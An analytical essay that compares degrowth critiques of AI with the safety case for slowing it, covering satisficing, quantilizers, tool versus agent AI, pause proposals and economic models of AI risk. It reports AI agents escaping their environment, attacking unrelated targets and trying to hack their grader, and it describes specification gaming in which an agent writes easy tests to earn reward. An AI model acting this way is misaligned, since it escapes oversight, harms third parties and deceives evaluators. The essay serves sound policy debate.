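*Artificial Intelligence in a degrowth context* (Meyers, 2024) applied the matrix to predictive maintenance. Sensors on factory machines send data to a machine-learning model, which predicts when a part will fail. Engineers can then repair the machine before it spoils a batch of goods or a pipe leaks. Other researchers had named this one of the more promising uses of AI against climate change.

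| Dimension | Question | Example of a contrast | Finding for predictive maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | What does it bring about between people? | Self-determination or outside control | Workers follow alerts that nobody can explain to them |
| Access | Who can build or use it, where and how? | Free or secret knowledge | A handful of companies make the chips, and factories hire outside experts |
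| Adaptability | How independent and linkable is it? | Changeable or fixed once finished | Workers can't alter or repair it, and it often needs a distant cloud service |
| Bio-interaction | How does it affect living things? | Biodegradable or toxic waste | Mining, electronic waste and constant power use |
| Appropriateness | Is the output worth the input in this place? | | Not assessed separately |

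Meyers traced most of these problems to three causes: the complexity of machine learning, its environmental damage, and the size of its infrastructure. She also marked the system down because it only reduces the harm a factory does and gives nothing useful back to nature. A composting toilet passes that test because it returns nutrients to the soil.

The result would look better if she had scored appropriateness. She treated it as a reminder to study a specific local case, but it is the only dimension that compares what a technology delivers with what it takes. If the system stops a solvent leaking into a river, or keeps a machine running for another five years, that barely affects its scores on the other four dimensions. She was also looking for limits to conviviality, so the table lists faults without weighing them against the benefits.

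A hospital's MRI scanner would fail on most of the same points, and few people would give it up. Meyers answers that Illich wanted a healthy balance between convivial tools and others, not for every tool to be convivial. That is sensible, but the matrix alone can't settle which non-convivial tools to keep.

The matrix works better for comparing two designs, which is how Meyers recommends using it. The three causes apply to all machine learning, but to different degrees. A factory that ran a small, open-source model on its own computer would depend much less on cloud companies. Meyers also suggests designing models whose decisions people can follow, recycling more electronics, putting computing under community control, and letting workers deliberate on whether to use such systems at all.

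### The economic alignment problem

Pueyo seems to have been the first writer to connect degrowth with very advanced AI, in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018). Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Pueyo criticized researchers for treating its risks as purely technical when they were also political, and used a thought experiment to explore the danger of superintelligence emerging under free-market policies. Hardly anyone followed this up for years.

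O'Neill and colleagues have now built a full programme on a similar idea. They argue that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is also an economic problem, because companies are building AI in an economy that pursues growth and neglects wellbeing and the environment. Competition and the need for profit push companies to hurry. If AI later becomes far more capable than people and has learned to pursue growth, they warn, "The opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself."

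They also worry about the growth that AI could bring. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add little more than 1% to American GDP in total over ten years, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, thinks growth could reach 30% a year by 2030, which would double the economy in under three years. To cut emissions 7% a year while growing 30%, a country would have to lower its emissions per dollar of GDP by 28% a year, compared with 8.8% when GDP grows 2%. O'Neill and colleagues think efficiency gains would fall far short of this. But they assume that cutting emissions stays about as hard as it is now, and machines able to expand the economy that fast might also build solar farms and electric steelworks much faster.

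They did one new piece of research, on work. Earlier studies had found that the jobs easiest to automate were also the least satisfying. To see whether this still holds, O'Neill and colleagues looked at 417 occupations. For each one they averaged the share of workers who were satisfied and the share who thought their job made the world a better place, using a survey of 2.7 million people from 2013 to 2015. They then compared this index with two estimates of how exposed each occupation is to automation:

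| | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What "exposure" means | Chance that computers could do the job | Share of tasks that AI software could at least halve in time |
| Difference in the index between no exposure and full exposure | −16.6 points | +4.6 points |
| Share of the differences between jobs that exposure explains | 27% | 1% |

On the newer estimate, satisfying jobs are about as exposed to AI as dull ones. The analysis doesn't show that AI now threatens satisfying jobs more. The 4.6-point difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 9 points, and exposure explains almost none of the variation. The two estimates also measure different things, so part of the change comes from using a different measure. A teacher who can mark homework in half the time counts as highly exposed, but might enjoy the job more.

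O'Neill and colleagues want governments to steer AI towards dangerous or monotonous work, such as data entry, and to leave teaching, care and art to people. They would spend the gains on guaranteed jobs in fields that markets undervalue. They prefer this to a universal basic income, which they fear would give people money but no purpose.

Their other main proposals concern AI itself. Developers would build systems that aim for "enough" instead of the maximum. The target would be what the economist Kate Raworth calls the Doughnut, where everyone's needs are met and the economy stays within planetary boundaries. Governments would treat AI as a global commons, turn the leading labs into collectively owned non-profits, and favour AI tools over agents that act by themselves. They would also cap the energy or computing power that AI may use, but as efficiency improves, an energy cap alone would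 slow AI only a little.

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can, might overcome a long-standing objection to socialism, that planning a whole economy is too complicated. People could then vote on plans that AI had drawn up to meet everyone's needs. This answers the complaint that the calculations are too hard, but not Hayek's objection that much of the relevant knowledge emerges only when people buy and sell. An AI planner could ask people what they wanted, but it would have to know a great deal about each of them. A household that depended on it for food and heating would also have little of the independence that Illich valued.

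### AI degrowth

Other advocates of degrowth worry less about the goals AI might have and more about how it contributes to growth today. In *Beyond Growth*, Lange and Schmelzer (2025) argue that Europe would find it hard to restore high growth and shouldn't try. They see no realistic way for digital technology to make growth sustainable, and recommend redistribution, economic security and sufficiency instead. In 2026 they published "The case for AI degrowth" in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

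*Artificial Intelligence or Capitalisms Golden Tool* (2025), an essay by Meyers on the German post-growth blog Postwachstum, explains how AI could raise growth more than earlier machines did. AI can automate communication and other work that seemed to need a person, and it can speed up the invention of products. The clothing company Shein, for example, uses machine learning to spot trends on social media and generate designs, and releases an average of about 2,000 new items a day. Some AI models also improve as they collect more data, whereas ordinary machines wear out.

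Meyers adds that society can choose what to do with higher productivity, which gives degrowth advocates a reason to want some AI. With flat output and productivity growing 1.5% a year, work-sharing would cut a 40-hour week to about 30 hours in 20 years. If AI raised that rate to 3%, the week could fall to about 22 hours with no loss of weekly pay, making the degrowth programme much easier to carry out. The obstacle is political, because employers and governments usually use the gain to produce more.

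In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called degrowth one of the "most dangerous" ideas in a long time and said technology was the only way to achieve sustainable growth. He has a commercial interest in saying this, but supporters of growth who don't sell AI, such as Klein and Thompson, hold similar views.

In *The Case for Digital Degrowth*, an excerpt from his book *Digital Degrowth* published by Truthdig, the sociologist Michael Kwet says that critics often grossly overstate AI's use of energy and water, which matters mainly in particular places. He argues that the digital economy does most of its environmental damage by adding to total growth and concentrating wealth. The energy figures support his first point. The second is harder to test because nobody can measure how much of a country's growth comes from digital technology.

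### Decomputing

Dan McQuillan, who teaches at Goldsmiths in London and wrote *Resisting AI* (2022), mainly targets data centres. He describes decomputing as "a logic for resisting datacentres" (quoted in HOLO, *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI*, 2024). He wants communities to act collectively, without waiting for the state, to limit computing that is out of balance with social and environmental justice.

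In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) makes a broader political case. He sees AI as one way powerful people are keeping control while the existing order breaks down, and the spread of data centres as a sign of an aggressive and misogynist politics. Decomputing combines degrowth and convivial technology with "deautomatisation", or handing tasks back to people. He calls it prefigurative, a word activists use for living now by the rules they want for the future. A small example would be a housing office that replaced its automated scoring of applicants with caseworkers and a tenants' panel.

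Decomputing has the advantage that people can begin locally, since a town can refuse a data centre or a school can drop a piece of software without a treaty or a new economic system. Its weakness is that the computing can move elsewhere, as happened with nuclear electricity and GM feed. McQuillan could reply that refusing still gives local people a say, and that many refusals together can change what is politically possible. That is true of some protest movements, but he would need to explain why investors wouldn't build where the protests were weakest.

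### Is AI worth keeping?

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system that helps doctors read X-rays. O'Neill and colleagues would probably approve, as long as it stays a specialised tool and doctors keep the interesting work. Meyers would want staff to decide whether to use it, and would ask whether the hospital could run it on equipment it controls. McQuillan might see it as a way to hide a shortage of radiologists. He discussed how AI hides the decline of public services in *Abolish AI!!*, an episode of Utrata's podcast *The Anti-Dystopians*. The slogan in the title is Utrata's, though, and limiting computing is a smaller demand than abolishing AI.

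The disagreement is about whether AI can be separated from the economy that produced it. O'Neill and colleagues think it can, and blame the incentives. McQuillan thinks AI's scale and the drive for control built into it reflect the politics behind it, so changing its owner wouldn't be enough. Meyers is in between. She observes that AI might never have existed under a different economic system, so people should ask whether it is worth repurposing.

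The history partly supports both sides. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, began in publicly funded research in the 1950s, so the basic idea doesn't depend on today's companies. But the enormous models do, because only investors expecting huge returns have paid for so much computing. A post-growth society might have built AI that reads X-rays without ever building a general chatbot.

The disagreement is clearest over public ownership. In *Beyond AI Futurism* (2025), Schwope and Schröder, who are not advocates of degrowth, want Europe to build public computing, open models and shared data, and to fund AI projects whose public value justifies their ecological harm. They cite a British study which found that only about one in seven AI companies works on a specific problem, while about one in five receives public money, and they conclude that governments have room to steer the sector. McQuillan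 rejects the liberal push for digital sovereignty, meaning national or European control of such systems, and argues that it helps "technofascism".

Schwope and Schröder are more convincing than McQuillan on services that people already rely on. If a health service is going to use AI anyway, patients are better off when the public can inspect the system and change it. McQuillan's objection is stronger against new national AI programmes, where ministers may promise democratic control but end up funding the same AI race.

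### Are AI systems trained to pursue economic growth?

O'Neill and colleagues say that developing AGI in a growth economy would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. They offer no evidence for this, and it doesn't match how developers train today's models. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then reward answers that human raters prefer, that pass automatic checks, or that follow the company's written rules, and neither stage measures GDP.

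The company's goals affect the model in less direct ways. A company that needs revenue will train its models for work that customers pay for, may reward answers that keep people talking, and may cut short its safety tests. A model could also pick up favourable views of growth from the text it is trained on. But a program that designs clothes for Shein can cause growth without having it as a goal. An AI agent told to maximise a firm's revenue would literally have a growth goal in its instructions, though the firm could change those without changing the economy.

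Many alignment failures have nothing to do with growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, discusses at length specification gaming, in which the rewards a system gets in training encourage bad behaviour. For example, an agent that writes both a program and its tests, and earns a reward whenever the program passes, can learn to write very easy tests. A non-profit lab in a steady-state economy would get the same result if it set up its training this way.

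So the economy influences how carefully companies look for such faults and how long they wait before release, which is a good reason for reform. But ending the pursuit of growth wouldn't solve the technical problem, and a government that expected it to might spend too little on research that could solve it.

### Does aiming for "enough" make a machine safer?

The economist Herbert Simon introduced "satisficing" to describe how people with limited time take the first option that is good enough. O'Neill and colleagues use it to mean meeting several needs at once within several limits, without pushing any one aim to the extreme. They contrast this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that pursues a single goal and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. They say such an outcome would be harder to imagine if AI had the task of getting the world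 into the Doughnut.

An agent with a moderate goal may still use extreme methods to reach it. Suppose an agent told to make at least 100 paperclips accepts the first plan that reaches 100. That plan could be to run a machine for ten minutes or to seize a factory, and this rule gives the agent no reason to prefer the smaller plan.

The protection also weakens as the target gets harder. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018), a study of learning algorithms, covers the extreme case, where the threshold is so high that only the best option passes and satisficing is the same as optimising. The Doughnut is a very demanding target, since the world now breaches several planetary boundaries while billions of people lack essentials. An AI told to fix all of this at once would have to search hard for effective plans, and these might well include controlling governments or farms.

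It could also satisfy the indicators without helping anyone. If they measure the share of people who lack food and the total pressure on the planet, a smaller population could improve both. Adding more thresholds, such as political freedom, rules out that option, but each needs its own measure, and a powerful system could find ways to influence the measures. Alignment researchers call this Goodhart's problem, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a study of the theory of AI agents, gives the example of trying to make it rain by carrying an umbrella.

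Researchers have tried to build the idea of "enough" into AI systems more carefully. A quantilizer, which the American researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, starts from a set of actions that people consider mostly safe, such as those a human expert might take. It ranks them by expected result and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. Suppose a randomly chosen action from the set is disastrous once in a million times. Even if every disastrous action falls in the best 1%, the chance of disaster rises only a hundredfold, to one in 10,000, whereas an agent that always took the top action could choose a disastrous one every time.

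The guarantee is real but limited. If the developer chooses from the best 0.1% to get better results, the worst-case chance of disaster rises to one in 1,000, so an agent making 10,000 decisions could cause ten disasters a day. *Embedded Agency* describes this as a knob that seems to improve performance but also increases the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning. It's also unclear where the trusted set of actions would come from for tasks no person has done. And a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the safeguard when it improves itself or builds another agent.

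*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) concludes that satisficing can stop an AI from accidentally exploiting others, but doesn't protect it from being exploited or prevent failures caused by many systems interacting. For example, a shop whose pricing program accepts a fair margin could lose its customers to a rival whose program tries every pricing strategy.

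Degrowth could help because, if fewer companies were trying to beat one another, a cautious machine would face fewer aggressive ones. Safety also reduces performance. Google DeepMind's paper discusses rewarding an agent only for an overseer's approval of each step, not for how its plans turn out later. This makes specification gaming less likely, but a simple version could leave the agent unable to plan far ahead. A lab with no rivals could accept that loss more easily. An economy that aims for "enough" therefore gives people more room to make safe machines, but someone still has to design them.

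The Doughnut is more useful as a test that people apply than as a goal for a machine, because a test doesn't require the AI to have the right goal. O'Neill and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical scenario in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity, but worsens employment, equality and social cohesion. It also reduces pressure on land and pollution from fertiliser, but increases carbon emissions and water use. A government could use a profile like this to decide which projects to fund. The information scientist Christoph Becker similarly wants to turn planetary boundaries and social rights into measurable limits on AI development.

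### Can tools compete with agents?

O'Neill and colleagues call AI convivial when people use it as a tool to solve specific problems, but not when it makes decisions for them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one such tool. O'Neill and colleagues also support a proposal from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues for a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it.

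They equate tools with conviviality, but a study they cite conflicts with this. The maintenance system that Meyers assessed is a tool in their sense, since it only predicts failures and leaves the repairs to people, yet it fell short on four dimensions. An agent running an open model on someone's own computer might do better, for example by helping them repair old software without a technician. Tool AI may well be safer than agents, but safety is a separate argument from conviviality.

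The harder problem is commercial, since an agent can save a firm more than a tool that assists its employees. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours and costs the firm €40 an hour. With an AI tool, the employee needs three hours, which saves €200. An agent does the task alone and the employee spends half an hour checking the result, which saves €300. If the agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of ten and each mistake costs the firm €1,000, the expected loss is €100 per task, and the tool and the agent save the same amount. With fewer mistakes, the agent saves more.

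Liability therefore matters, because a firm is more likely to choose the tool if it has to pay for the harm its agents do to other people as well as to itself. The European Commission's decision to drop its AI liability directive weakened one incentive that might have favoured tools. But agents will probably keep getting more reliable, and firms would then choose them for most routine work even under full liability. The rapid growth in capacity to run agents suggests that the market already favours them.

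Governments could restrict AI agents, as they banned reproductive cloning, but companies have far more to gain from agents than anyone had from cloning people. The restriction would also be hard to enforce, because a programmer can turn a tool into an agent with a short program that carries out the tool's suggestions and sends back the results. A rule would have to cover how people use a model as well as what its developer sells.

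Bengio and his colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing that a scientist AI could also check agents' plans and block those that look too dangerous. Tools would then be useful even if they lost the market for office work. Tool AI probably has its best chance in science and medicine, where a good prediction is valuable in itself and a person has to take responsibility for the decision anyway.

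### Would non-profit or state labs race less?

The last part of the programme concerns ownership. O'Neill and colleagues think labs would compete less if they no longer worked for profit. They cite research suggesting that non-profit and worker-controlled businesses serve people's needs better, but that research covers businesses in general rather than AI labs specifically.

The record of AI labs is not encouraging. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because it needed far more money for computing than donors were giving. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its managers can legally weigh other goals against profit, but it has still kept pace with its rivals. A single non-profit lab competing with profit-seeking ones has to raise the same enormous sums. O'Neill and colleagues want to convert all the leading labs together, which would also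 change the competition each one faces, so this record isn't a fair test of their proposal.

Mint's opinion column *Data-centre slowdown* gives two reasons besides profit for AI labs to race. The leaders of the top labs don't trust one another with very powerful AI, and Americans fear that China will catch up. Both motives would remain in a non-profit. The column also says that heavy spending on training forces labs to earn revenue quickly. A publicly funded lab wouldn't have to recover its costs by selling products, so it could test for longer before release. But if its funders feared China, it would probably do the research just as fast.

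States can race hard without a profit motive. Government-owned American and Soviet weapons laboratories competed for four decades. When O'Neill and colleagues argue for nationalising AI, they quote Aschenbrenner, who finds it "insane" that the American government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. But he wants a government project largely so that the United States can stay ahead of its rivals.

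Treating AI as a commons is also difficult because AI models aren't depleted by use. Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist whose work O'Neill and colleagues draw on, studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water without ruining them. One person's catch leaves fewer fish for the rest, but a finished AI model can serve any number of people with enough computing power. Chips, energy and some kinds of data are scarce, so shared rules make most sense for those. Safety researchers might also worry that an AI commons would put dangerous models in everyone's hands, but a commons can restrict access. The successful groups in Ostrom's research decided who belonged, monitored members and punished those who broke the rules.

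An international laboratory fits that description better than a national one. O'Neill and colleagues suggest something like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. Such a laboratory would reduce racing only if every country able to build the most advanced AI joined and none kept a secret project at home. CERN's members had little to fear from one another's physics, but AI has obvious military uses. Governments that merged their leading labs would therefore want to inspect one another's data centres, just as they would if they agreed to slow AI down.

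## How does degrowth differ from the safety case for slowing AI?

Many people who want to slow AI do not oppose economic growth, and some run companies that build AI. They fear that systems more capable than people could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, and they want to delay development until safeguards improve.

### The argument for waiting

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The usual argument has four steps. Companies are trying to build superintelligence. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its aims into it line by line, so they can't be sure what it will do in a new situation. If it pursues the wrong thing and can outwit its overseers, they may be unable to correct it. And companies are improving what AI can do faster than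 anyone is improving the means of controlling it.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, argues that a nuclear warhead does nothing until a person decides to use it, whereas a superintelligent system would act on its own objectives.

Recent events bear mostly on the last two steps. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents left the environment the company had set up for them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of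 dollars of damage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

The break-in is good evidence that capable agents can pursue aims their makers didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence that they could defeat everyone who tried to stop them, since nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The argument from this incident to extinction depends on forecasts of how quickly AI will improve.

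### From a six-month pause to a speed limit

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree. Labs would use the pause to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the leading labs did not pause.

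Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a computer network. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger. His company didn't pause, so this view is convenient for him, but it is sound as far as alignment research goes. It ignores the signatories' other demand, for regulators, auditors and liability rules. These take years to set up, and governments could have started on them before there were dangerous models to study.

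In October 2025 the same institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 134,000 people have signed. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and "strong public buy-in". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, calls this simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". His description fits the first condition better than the second, because the prohibition would stand if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it.

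The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The 5% figure doesn't show that, because someone can want AI to be regulated and still want their country to develop superintelligence first.

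In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, made a more modest request. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. It didn't ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and it left open when the tools should be used.

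Amodei went further at the end of November. He told Congress what he thinks a law should contain, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out his five principles:

- Companies must assess risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- A government agency or an approved third party tests and audits the models, and officials can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
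- Independent evaluators work inside the labs with access close to an employee's.
- A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much stronger model to improve the next one, and the agency can extend the wait.
- Officials can stop the training or release of a model whose safeguards don't match its abilities.

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one more quickly. If one generation took 12 months to develop and each new model halved the time for its successor, the following generations would take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. In theory, there would be no limit to how many could arrive within two years. With a compulsory 75-day wait, a lab could complete at most about five generations a year, and people would have ten weeks to examine each model before it helped design another.

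Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, and will delay again if its security and alignment work isn't ready. It is also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may do research on its successors.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed two principles for the company and its rivals. One would limit how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and that limit could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. The other would set a series of capability thresholds that a lab may pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. They suggest measuring capability mainly by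 perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, supplemented by other tests.

Perplexity has a weakness as a legal limit because it mostly reflects the first stage of training, and labs make large gains afterwards by rewarding a model for solving problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

Some campaigners and lawmakers want to ban superintelligence. In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced a bill in September to prohibit it, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill for a permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) that slowing down would do "nothing" about the threat. He is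 right only if no amount of extra research would make such a system controllable. If research helps even a little, more time for it lowers the risk.

### Would degrowth accept safe AI?

| | Safety case for slowing AI | Degrowth |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Loss of control, or catastrophic misuse | Ecological damage, and too little wellbeing in return |
| Target | A handful of the most capable systems | Total production and consumption in rich countries |
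| Duration | From weeks to years, or indefinite under a ban | Decades, followed by a stable, smaller economy |
| What would end it | Adequate safeguards and, for some, public consent | A return to ecological limits with everyone's needs met |
| Attitude to growth | Usually welcome once AI is safe | Rejected as a goal for rich countries |

The two camps differ most sharply in the last row. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and create "a world of abundance". He wants to slow down to avoid losing that future. Even the signatories of the 2023 letter, who asked whether people should automate away fulfilling jobs, promised a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the systems it already had.

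Suppose researchers solved alignment tomorrow, and obedient AI raised growth in rich countries to 10% a year. Amodei would have most of what he wants. To cut emissions by 7% a year, those countries would have to lower emissions per dollar of GDP by 15.5% a year, nearly twice the rate needed at 2% growth. Degrowth advocates would doubt that this is possible, and would add that a richer economy also uses more land, metal and water. Most safety advocates don't object to such growth in itself, and might regard its environmental effects as a problem for carbon taxes or AI to solve.

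A small, efficient lab could train a dangerously capable system on wind power and a few thousand chips. Its resource use would not trouble an ecological economist, though post-growth writers who worry about the goals AI is trained to pursue would object on other grounds. Policies meant to reduce resource use often do little for AI safety, and vice versa. Anthropic's delay probably saved little electricity, because a lab that postpones a training run can use the same computers to serve customers. An energy cap would do little to delay a dangerous model.

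The safety proposals are closer to responsible stagnation than to degrowth. They would slow one line of innovation for a stated reason while the rest of AI continued, and de Saille and Medvecky asked for little more than that. Safety advocates have also tried to supply a rule for when to stop and resume work, which de Saille and Medvecky did not. The advocates' test of "broad scientific consensus" is vague, but a project could fail to meet it.

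### How much risk is growth worth?

Accelerationists and advocates of a pause agree that AI may bring both great wealth and some danger. The American economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), worked out how much danger the wealth would justify. In his simplest model, using AI makes each person's consumption grow by a rate g every year, and each year of use carries a probability δ (delta) that it kills everyone. Society uses AI for T years and then stops. Survivors keep their higher consumption and face no further risk. Society chooses T to make this as large as possible:

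expected wellbeing = e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving T years. The second is the wellbeing, u, of people whose consumption has grown from c₀ for T years. Jones measures wellbeing with a standard formula:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

The constant ū reflects the value of being alive, and the wellbeing of the dead is set to zero. Gamma (γ) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and so how averse people are to risk. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing has an upper limit however much people consume.

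Jones assumes that AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year. He also assumes that a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, based on what Americans will pay to avoid fatal risks. One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and costs a 1% chance of losing everything. It is therefore worth having until a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, because 10% ÷ 1% = 10. People value their lives more highly as they get richer, so at some point they should stop. How soon depends on γ:

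| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

A society with a γ of 1 would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while one with a γ of 2 would stop within five years. The result is just as sensitive to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 2%, a society should stop once a year of life is worth five years' consumption, rather than ten. A year of life is already worth six, so no society in the table should start.

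γ matters for degrowth because it describes how much rich people gain from becoming richer. Advocates who believe that extra income does little for people in rich countries are in effect assuming a high γ, so they should reject almost any risk of extinction taken for the sake of growth. Surveys in which happiness rises with the percentage change in income point to a γ near 1, where the model accepts the most risk. But those surveys compare ordinary incomes, so they don't measure how much the last doubling of consumption was worth to someone who consumes 55 times today's average.

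Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives. Extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people should accept more danger to get them. If AI halved death rates, even a society with a γ of 2 or 3 would accept a one-off extinction risk of roughly a quarter or more. This is the model's strongest reason to develop AI quickly, and degrowth advocates rarely discuss it, since a cure for cancer isn't the sort of growth they object to.

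The simple model assumes that the yearly risk is fixed, but safety advocates want a pause because they think the risk can be reduced. With a γ of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, using AI for the best length of time raises expected wellbeing by about 1.4%. If a pause first allowed researchers to halve the risk, the gain would be about 5.2%. The model also leaves out the loss to people who die during a pause and miss AI's benefits, which would reduce the gain.

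### Could faster growth be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue that speeding up technology usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, partly because it shortens the time humanity spends in danger. Suppose humanity has to pass through a period in which it can destroy itself but can't yet protect itself, and the risk is 0.2% a year. Over 100 years the total risk is about 18%, but if growth is twice as fast and the period lasts 50 years, the total is under 10%.

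The other part of the argument is that people spend a larger share of their income on safety as they get richer, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, as air pollution has in many rich countries. Faster growth makes the decline start sooner.

All of this assumes that the danger comes from living with a technology, as with stockpiles of nuclear weapons. The danger may instead come from each new step, such as switching on a more capable model. A hundred steps at 0.2% each carry a total risk of 18% however quickly they are taken. If hurrying cuts testing and raises the risk per step to 0.3%, the total rises to 26%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that direct risks from acceleration, or bad enough policy, can reverse their result. Losing control of a new model looks much more like a risk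 from new steps, so their argument gives weak support for hurrying AI. It gives better support for not slowing the whole economy, because a richer society can afford more vaccines, inspectors and safety research.

Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions about delay depending on whom he counts. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live. Humanity could last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. He therefore argued that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

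In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom counted only people alive now, all of whom will otherwise die. Healthy 20-year-olds die so rarely that someone who kept their death rate for good would live about 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence granted this, a person with 40 years left would gain expected years of life unless the chance of it killing them was above about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years. He still favours some delay. He would move quickly until a lab has a system close to superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully, because researchers learn most about safety when they can study the actual system.

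The 97% figure assumes that the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth, and that AI can stop ageing. It also leaves out unborn grandchildren and the wish for humanity to continue, which many people hold strongly even though they expect to die. The case for a short, late pause is stronger because it still holds if we also count future generations. It is also consistent with Amodei's view that the value of extra time depends on having something worth studying.

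### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Andreessen's manifesto in the 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for most technology but thinks its direction matters as well as its speed. His alternative, "d/acc", is to accelerate defensive technology, though the "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic. Examples include air filters and virus monitoring against pandemics, software mathematically proven to have no exploitable flaws, and tools that help large groups of people check disputed claims. If defence is easier than attack, people can protect themselves without giving sweeping powers to a government or a company.

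Buterin's programme appeals to people on several sides because nobody has to give anything up. Andreessen's followers get more invention, safety advocates get protection, and an admirer of Illich would like the emphasis on tools that ordinary people control. But many tools can be used for both attack and defence. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders haven't fixed. Defensive tools such as air filters would also do little against an AI that could outthink the people relying on them.

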